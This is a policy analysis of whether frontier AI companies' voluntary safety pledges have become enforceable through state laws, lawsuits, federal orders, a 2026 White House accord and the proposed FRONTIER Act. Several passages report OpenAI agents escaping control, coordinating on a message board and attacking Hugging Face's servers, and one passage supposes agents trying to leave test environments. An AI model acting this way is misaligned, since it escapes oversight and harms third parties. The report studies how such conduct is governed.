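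Senator Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is probably right that it would have required the attack to be reported, because it defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own, outside any user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. It is much harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack, although its yearly audits were due to begin in January 2026.

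Without a compulsory audit, outsiders saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. It let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. Among other things, the researchers found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded, so they could not establish whether OpenAI had followed its own rules.

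### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 so that it would require developers both to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and to adopt stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier the company had asked Newsom to let federal or European agreements stand in for state requirements.

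The request fits the commercial step in the ratchet. OpenAI said its new safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a law requiring rivals to adopt them would reduce its disadvantage. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the costs could protect established developers from newcomers, but added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, and that motive is difficult to separate from the other two.

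The closest example of a framework working as its designers intended also came that month, when OpenAI said that Astra, a model still in development, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. The company paused only some internal work on the model, and only until it had stronger security controls. Its framework requires safeguards at that level even during development, and ignoring that requirement had been illegal under SB 53 since January. The law may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing attack by its own models and might have done the same without any statute.

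### California sues under older laws

Bonta had begun preparing for AI cases before the Hugging Face attack. In February he said his office was building an AI accountability programme, while it investigated xAI over sexualised images made by its chatbot (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). By early September he had announced a formal investigation of the attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month and sued the company on 16 November.

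The first page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

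OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It cited stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which SB 53 forbids if those policies are part of the company's published framework. Unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could become part of the case. Still, Bonta had practical reasons to lead with other laws. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press, whereas SB 53 provides for modest fines. Under those other laws, he also doesn't have to prove that the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical incident or that a vague clause in a framework required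 something OpenAI didn't do.

If California wins, OpenAI's safety promises will have had legal consequences, but mainly through laws that predate them by decades. The win would be poor evidence for the ratchet, since the state could have brought a similar case without SB 53.

Other states have also turned to general law. In August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, demanded information from OpenAI about the attack to determine whether its failure to keep its products safe had violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Florida had sued the company in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance.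 Florida has no equivalent of SB 53, and its case does not depend on one. But the case concerns an existing consumer product more than the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address.

### Anthropic rewrites its pause

A company can also escape a promise by changing it. Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The new version removed the unconditional commitment to pause training if safeguards fell behind.

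Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations. The company still says it would delay a dangerous model in some circumstances, chiefly if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it doesn't treat the goals as firm commitments. It will also publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Like the state legislatures, Anthropic replaced a duty to act with duties to disclose.

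The company gave several reasons. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for drastic action. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards, such as protecting model weights against the best-resourced governments. And if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

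Anthropic, which did the most to promote the ratchet, also assessed its original hope that such policies would contribute to regulation. It counted the laws in California and New York and the EU's code as successes, because governments had begun to require the kind of framework that companies first wrote voluntarily. But it said that government action had been slow overall and that safety had made little progress at the federal level. Its strictest promises had depended on other developers eventually facing similar limits. It concluded that the ratchet had worked for publishing frameworks but not yet for pausing.

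Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change, telling TIME that it would help nobody if the company stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but saw the revision as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also feared that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

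Anthropic's later conduct gives its defenders some support. The company withheld Mythos from general release two months after weakening the pledge, so it can evidently show restraint without a promise. But the old commitment was meant to bind the company when restraint went against its interests, and it can't do that if the company withdraws it first.

SB 53 did not prevent the revision and might not have applied to it. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the act's requirements, and it described the scaling policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law. A company can have an honest reason for this separation, since it may want to set itself goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. But the separation also lets a developer put its strongest commitments in a document the state probably can't enforce and use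 more cautious wording in the one it can.

OpenAI loosened its own framework in April 2025, before SB 53 was final. It added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so part of its restraint, like Anthropic's, depends on its rivals. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

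### Liability without a new statute

A pledge can matter in court even if no AI law enforces it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it must show that a statement or practice was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affected their decisions.

The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which no general federal law had required them to write. A first deception case usually ends in an order, and large fines come only if the company violates it. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order to settle charges that it had broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

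Deception law works best against precise promises. If a company says that it tests every new model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, the FTC can compare the promise with what the company did. The agency would also have to show that customers cared about the promise. It has announced no case against a company for breaking the White House or Seoul commitments.

State deception laws are broadly similar, and California's suit against OpenAI is the most important test of them so far. Bonta's argument that the company's assurances were misleading doesn't depend on whether a law required OpenAI to give them.

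Securities law protects investors in much the same way. A company that sells shares may not mislead buyers about facts that matter to the value of their investment. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. An investor could make a similar argument about a safety pledge if a developer hid that it was ignoring its framework and the developer's shares fell when the truth emerged. But courts tend to dismiss suits based on generally optimistic statements, such as that a company takes safety seriously.

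Both kinds of law punish a company for saying something untrue, so a developer that promises nothing faces less legal risk than one that promises a great deal and falls short. The unwelcome side effect is that a cautious lawyer would advise the second developer to promise less.

Negligence law can also apply to a company that has made no public commitment. An injured person can sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care, and may use common industry practice as evidence of what care was reasonable. In a 2024 RAND report, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers that don't follow leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability. If most frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, partly because of their pledges, a rival that skips the tests will find its decision harder to defend.

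A company can follow common practice and still be negligent, however. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers therefore can't protect themselves by all adopting the same weak framework.

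Plaintiffs have begun to cite developers' safety practices in lawsuits against them. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man whose mental health deteriorated while he was using GPT-4o. It alleges that Altman overruled the company's safety team and cut months of testing to one week to keep up with competitors. It also quotes Altman's public assurance that OpenAI was committed to doing more on safety. The plaintiff would still have to prove these allegations and show that proper testing would have prevented the harm.

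The main weakness of negligence law as a substitute for regulation is that it requires an injured plaintiff. It applies after the harm is done, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale the frameworks are meant to prevent.

A regulator can also obtain a safety promise directly from a company that wants something from it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta used his authority over charitable assets to negotiate concessions, including a promise to prioritise safety, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). But such an agreement binds only one company, and an attorney general rarely has that much leverage.

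### What would prove that the rules bind

The best proof that the new rules bind would be a company giving up something valuable because SB 53 requires it to. For example, a developer might postpone a profitable release until it had built the safeguards in its framework, and its internal records might show that it waited because of the legal duty. OpenAI's pause on Astra could turn out to be such a case, but no public evidence shows what part the law played.

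A successful enforcement action would be nearly as convincing, even without a large fine. If a court rejected a developer's convenient reading of its own framework, every other company would have to take the wording of its own framework more seriously. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been a good opportunity, because the framework, the model report and OpenAI's explanation are already public.

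The first incident summary will help show whether the reporting duty works, even if it gives only an anonymous total. If the state reports no critical incidents for a year in which one developer admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times, either the definition is too narrow to provide any warning or companies aren't reporting what they should. Legislators could broaden the definition by removing the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. They would need auditors to address underreporting, and Illinois won't require those until 2028.

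## The US federal government: an order repealed and a new pledge signed

Two years before SB 53 took effect, the US government was requiring AI developers to report the results of their safety tests. President Joe Biden imposed this requirement by executive order, without a new act of Congress. The requirement lasted about a year, until President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

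### A reporting duty within three months

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about three months after the first White House signing. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* mostly instructed federal agencies, but one section placed duties on companies. That section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information.

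The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. A company that was developing a covered model, or intended to, had to tell the department about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives

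On 29 January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to require these reports. Anyone who wilfully refuses a demand under the Act risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, the order covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Grok-3, the first model above the main threshold, came out a month after the repeal, so for general-purpose models the reporting duty mostly applied to systems that companies were still planning or training.

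In this way, the order gave some legal force to three of the eight White House commitments: red-teaming, sharing information with the government and protecting model weights. But it didn't require companies to run any test or meet any security standard. Like the later state laws, it turned promises to act into duties to disclose, though here companies had to disclose only to the government. On marking AI-made content, the order only told the Commerce Department to develop guidance.

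In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the fact sheet that announced the first signatures in July 2023, the White House said it was already developing an executive order, so the pledges can't have given it the idea. When Biden signed the order, the White House described it as building on the work that had led to the pledges. The same officials planned both, which fits the common-cause account better than the ratchet. The pledges may still have made the order easier to introduce, since a company that had just promised to test its models and share what it learned could hardly object to reporting the results.

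### Why an executive order is a weak catch

Almost nothing makes an executive order slow or difficult to repeal. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025. He needed neither a vote in Congress nor a public consultation.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have been harder to repeal than the order. It would have required quarterly reports from no more than 15 companies, by the department's estimate. To withdraw a finished regulation, an agency normally has to publish its reasons, invite comments and be ready to defend the decision in court. Commerce never finished this one, and even if it had, a hostile administration could have stopped enforcing it while preparing the repeal.

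The order also relied on a contestable use of the Defense Production Act. A president can use only powers that the Constitution or Congress has granted, so Biden had to treat safety test results for commercial AI models as information about national defence. Critics called this an abuse of the Act, and a court might have agreed. A year was also too short for a regulator to become established or for companies to build their compliance systems around the order, both of which usually protect a rule from repeal.

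*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulation, describes a problem wider than one repealed order: Congress is slow and divided, courts have made agency rules easier to challenge, and AI policy varies from one president to the next. It therefore predicts more reliance on "soft law", meaning standards without legal force.

The repeal did not affect the pledges, because they were the companies' own promises. No signatory publicly renounced them. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had removed references to the pledges from its website, but the company said it remained committed to them and would restore a mention. The pledges were to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", and after the repeal no federal regulation did.

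Two by-products of Biden's policy also survived. State legislators kept the order's main compute threshold, and the US AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It went on testing models from companies that agreed to take part.

### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

The Trump administration set out to reduce regulation, and in December 2025 the president signed an order against state AI laws. Officials began to reconsider after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, the first time it had done so under Trump. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've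 been proven safe".

The order Trump signed at the start of June only set up a voluntary framework through which companies could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. CAISI also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as it already did with Anthropic and OpenAI. These events support the early steps of the ratchet, because a company's voluntary restraint alerted officials to a danger and led them to consider a rule. But the officials then settled for another voluntary arrangement.

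On 12 June the government used compulsory powers after all, issuing an export-control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked people who weren't US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, probably because a company selling access online can't easily check every customer's citizenship, and restored them on 1 July.

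An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. The analysis also noted that OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer may legally skip the voluntary review, but if it knows that Commerce can force a model off the market within days, it has good reason to seek approval first, as it would under a licensing law.

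The comparison to licensing is imperfect, because under an ordinary licensing law a company can read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal if it loses. Two cases are also weak evidence of a system. Still, even a loose version of this power goes further than SB 53, which doesn't let California block a release.

If Lawfare is right, the government has binding power over frontier models even though no one has codified the companies' promises. Export-control law applies regardless of whether a developer has a safety framework or has followed it, so a company could keep every pledge and still lose access to its customers. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls the power used against the two models a "kill switch" and argues that it also threatens any future statute, because an administration that can act through opaque enforcement letters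 will ignore a framework passed by Congress whenever it gets in the way.

### What six companies signed in September 2026

After the summer's incidents with rogue agents, some industry leaders, especially Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House, and they signed a one-page text titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

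Trump calls the pledge the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects another order he signed that day, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Jensen Huang signed the pledge for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Amodei for Anthropic. All six companies had already made the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign this one.

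The text starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out "four layers of controls and audits", most of which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes in full:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
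2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

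The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The first layer covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which California officials decided OpenAI did not have to report under SB 53. Under the accord, a model that breaks into another company's servers counts as a failure of control even if it causes no catastrophe. The other three layers address weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues had found in the companies' own frameworks, particularly in internal audit.

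The pledge's wording is softer than some press reports suggested. Companies "should implement" the four layers, which is closer to a recommendation than a requirement. In a later, firmer passage, the signatories agree that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in laws or regulations eventually, but commit to them regardless.

### "Morally binding"

Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord sets no penalties, and no government body is responsible for enforcing it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

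Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure the company repairs the system but decides to wait until after a product launch. The accord gives no official a right to see the audit, so the government might never find out, and the company would owe no penalty if it did. In Illinois, by contrast, the public and the attorney general will both learn the main findings of each required audit.

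No agency could easily take over as enforcer. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner argued that a judge would wonder how the Federal Trade Commission could enforce an earlier White House agreement, which was voluntary and which the agency had not joined. They added that Congress had given the agency no authority over the agreement's subject. Trump can't create that authority by signing the new accord, since a president's signature on a pledge doesn't expand an agency's powers.

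The accord could still have indirect legal effects. If a company falsely told customers that it had all four layers in place, consumer protection agencies could take action against it. A developer that copied the four layers into its published framework would have to follow them under SB 53. The board committee may matter most, because in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore warnings about a serious danger to the business. These suits are hard to win, but a written audit report would make it harder for directors to claim that they didn't know.

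### The first deadlines

Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to take the policy further. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

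The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, in xAI's place, and the White House announced the first ones. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
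| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated roadmap for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The dates make the accord more concrete than the 2023 commitments, which had none. Outsiders could check the Seoul deadline because it required each company to publish a document, but only one of these five items, the roadmap, involves a public announcement. A company could meet every deadline in the table before anyone had audited a model, because the companies have no date by which their auditors must finish and the last item is only an aim, as the White House's wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* confirms.

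### A step, a substitute or a fresh start

The accord asks for more than the 2023 commitments in corporate oversight and for less in almost everything else.

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, later sixteen | Six companies and the president |
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outside experts | Monitoring during training and deployment |
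| Outside scrutiny | Experts help to attack the model | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Board oversight | None | A committee of independent directors |
| Public reports on models | For every significant new model | Not among the four layers |
| Protection of model weights | Limited access and an insider-threat programme | Not among the four layers |
| Future law | Pledges last until regulations cover the same issues | Codification "may make sense" |
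| Penalty or enforcer | None | None |

The four layers also omit the hardest promise these companies had made in Seoul, which was to set a threshold at which they would withhold a model. They do include an outside check on whether a company's controls work. Legislators in California and New York had dropped compulsory audits from their bills, so on this point the voluntary pledge goes further than two of the three state laws.

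Several signatories presented the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei also called it a start. The comparison with 2023 is discouraging, because many of the same companies had made a similar promise three years earlier in almost the same words. Jeff Zients, then Biden's chief of staff, had described those first White House commitments as "a good start, but it's just a start", as Michigan Public (2023) reported.

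OpenAI still treated the earlier pledges as groundwork for a law. In June 2026, the day after Trump's order on voluntary review, it published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which lists the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a safety framework. The company also proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

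The administration's statements suggest that it sees the pledge as a substitute for binding law. Unlike Biden in 2023, Trump opposed new federal legislation, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance welcomed working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei's caution with the reaction of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

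The White House had considered a stronger design. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that American brokers fund to regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and a federal agency supervises it. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar plan developed with Bessent's involvement, as Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The accord kept self-regulation but left out fines and federal supervision.

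Outside opinion was divided. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, is broadly favourable. It treats the accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation but finds that other questions remain open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the approach, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race would reduce the risks.

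For now the accord serves as a substitute for federal legislation, but it is less clear whether it has forestalled any. Trump opposed legislation before the companies signed, which fits Lyon's model of voluntary agreements well. In that model, a government turns to a weak tool because a stronger one is politically infeasible. But the accord came when public alarm about rogue agents was high, and most of the leading American developers signed it. Malhotra and colleagues found that industry-wide promises do the most to reduce demand for strict regulation. Opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate on the day of the signing, but the timing alone doesn't show that the accord was the reason.

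The federal government is again relying on a promise from the companies, as it did in 2023, but California and the EU now regulate the same developers, and New York and Illinois will begin to do so in January. The task force could still recommend a law in February.

### The four tests at the federal level

Biden's order turned three of the White House commitments into reporting duties. The June export-control action matched none of the companies' promises. Its effect resembled that of the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model, but the government made the decision and didn't apply the company's own thresholds.

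The record links Biden's order to the pledges, but as two parts of one plan rather than as cause and effect. The accord can't yet pass the test for causation because no federal rule has followed from it. If one does, the sentence about codification will be useful evidence of a causal link, particularly if lawmakers copy the four layers.

The order had legal force, and people who wilfully refused to report could face prison, although the government announced no prosecutions. The export-control directive had the most immediate effect of the measures described here, because it removed two models from the market. The accord has no legal force of its own.

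Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it with a single signature. The voluntary testing agreements outlasted it.

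## Congress: bills to codify the promises and the fight over state law

Trump revoked Biden's order on his own, but repealing a federal statute takes another act of Congress. A statute could therefore make the companies' promises binding across the country and keep them binding after a change of president. Congress could also undo the rules that California, New York and Illinois have already built on those promises. Under the constitutional doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject.

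### Floors, ceilings and the Illinois audit

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more. The federal minimum wage is a floor of $7.25 an hour, and many states set a higher one. A federal ceiling forbids states from going further. For example, a state can't require a nutrition label that differs from the national one.

The choice matters most for a duty that only one state has imposed. From January 2028 Illinois will make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. What happens to that audit depends on the kind of law Congress passes:

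| What Congress passes | Does the Illinois audit survive? | Is there a national audit? | Can Illinois later demand more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Yes | No | Yes |
| A floor with a yearly audit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A ceiling with a yearly audit | No | Yes | No |
| A ceiling without an audit | No | No | No |

A federal ceiling that includes an audit requirement is the hardest of these options to judge. Most companies would face much the same audit as before, and developers that stayed out of Illinois would face it too. But Illinois could no longer fix weaknesses in the audit, and a later Congress could abolish the audit while keeping the ban on state laws. Other states also couldn't add new duties, as Illinois did when it copied California's law and added an audit.

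### Removing state law and putting nothing in its place

Congress's first serious attempt to block state AI laws would have set no federal rules in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate was using a budget procedure limited to measures that affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

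The vote count overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to remove it after the deal collapsed. The result still mattered for turning voluntary commitments into binding law. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act only weeks earlier, and SB 53 was still a bill. If the moratorium had survived, each state would have had to choose between enforcing its law and taking the federal broadband money.

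Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed the moratorium in a New York Times article that June because it would remove state rules without replacing them. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead, and accepted that it could supersede state laws.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An order can't repeal a state law, so this one gave federal agencies other ways to put pressure on the states:

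- The Justice Department would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some broadband money.
- White House advisers would draft a federal law to preempt state ones.

The task force appears not to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, still treated the California, New York and Illinois laws as enacted. The laws would be hard to challenge. One likely argument is that a state may not burden interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. Another is that disclosure laws compel speech, though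 California's working group had expected factual disclosure rules to fare well in court.

### The Great American AI Act

By 2026, supporters of preemption had begun to offer federal safety rules in return. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text for comment that they had not yet introduced. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits every six months of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards.

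The draft's limit on state law was milder than the moratorium because states would have recovered their powers after three years unless Congress acted again. Accounts differ on how much state law it would have displaced. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not have overridden existing laws like the one Illinois had just passed, which is hard to reconcile with a freeze on state laws about AI development.

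House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child safety and civil rights laws for nothing. A safety group complained to Roll Call that the draft also did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

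### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the larger draft's frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as co-sponsors. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, and a statement from Trahan's office called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

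The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, register, and report on the risks of internal use |
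| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

Much of this comes from the state laws. The yearly audit closely follows the one in Illinois, including the rule that a developer may make auditors read documents on its premises. But the bill is stricter than the state laws in several places. Its size test would cover a start-up that spends billions before it sells much, which the states' revenue test misses. Loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights would count as a critical incident even if nobody died or was injured, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

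The fines would also grow with time, because each day counts as a new violation. The limit per violation is $1 million, as in California. In the earlier example, a company gains $50 million by launching a model two months before its promised safeguards are ready. California could fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, 60 days without the safeguards could bring fines of up to $60 million, more than the company gained by launching early.

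**Licensed assessors.** The yearly audit would check only whether a company followed its framework. The six-monthly assessment of the largest developers would judge whether the framework is good enough, which no state lets anyone decide. A new under secretary of commerce would license the assessors after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry. The assessor would send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say how it will carry out any recommended corrections, and the assessor would have another week to judge whether the plan is adequate. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

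The standard these assessors would apply is weaker than the process around it, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model should bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. Large enough benefits could excuse almost any risk. In Seoul, by contrast, the companies promised to name risks they would not accept and to stop if they couldn't reduce them. The bill also doesn't expressly require a company to carry out the assessor's recommendations, although the under secretary could write rules on when it must.

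**Emergency orders.** If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
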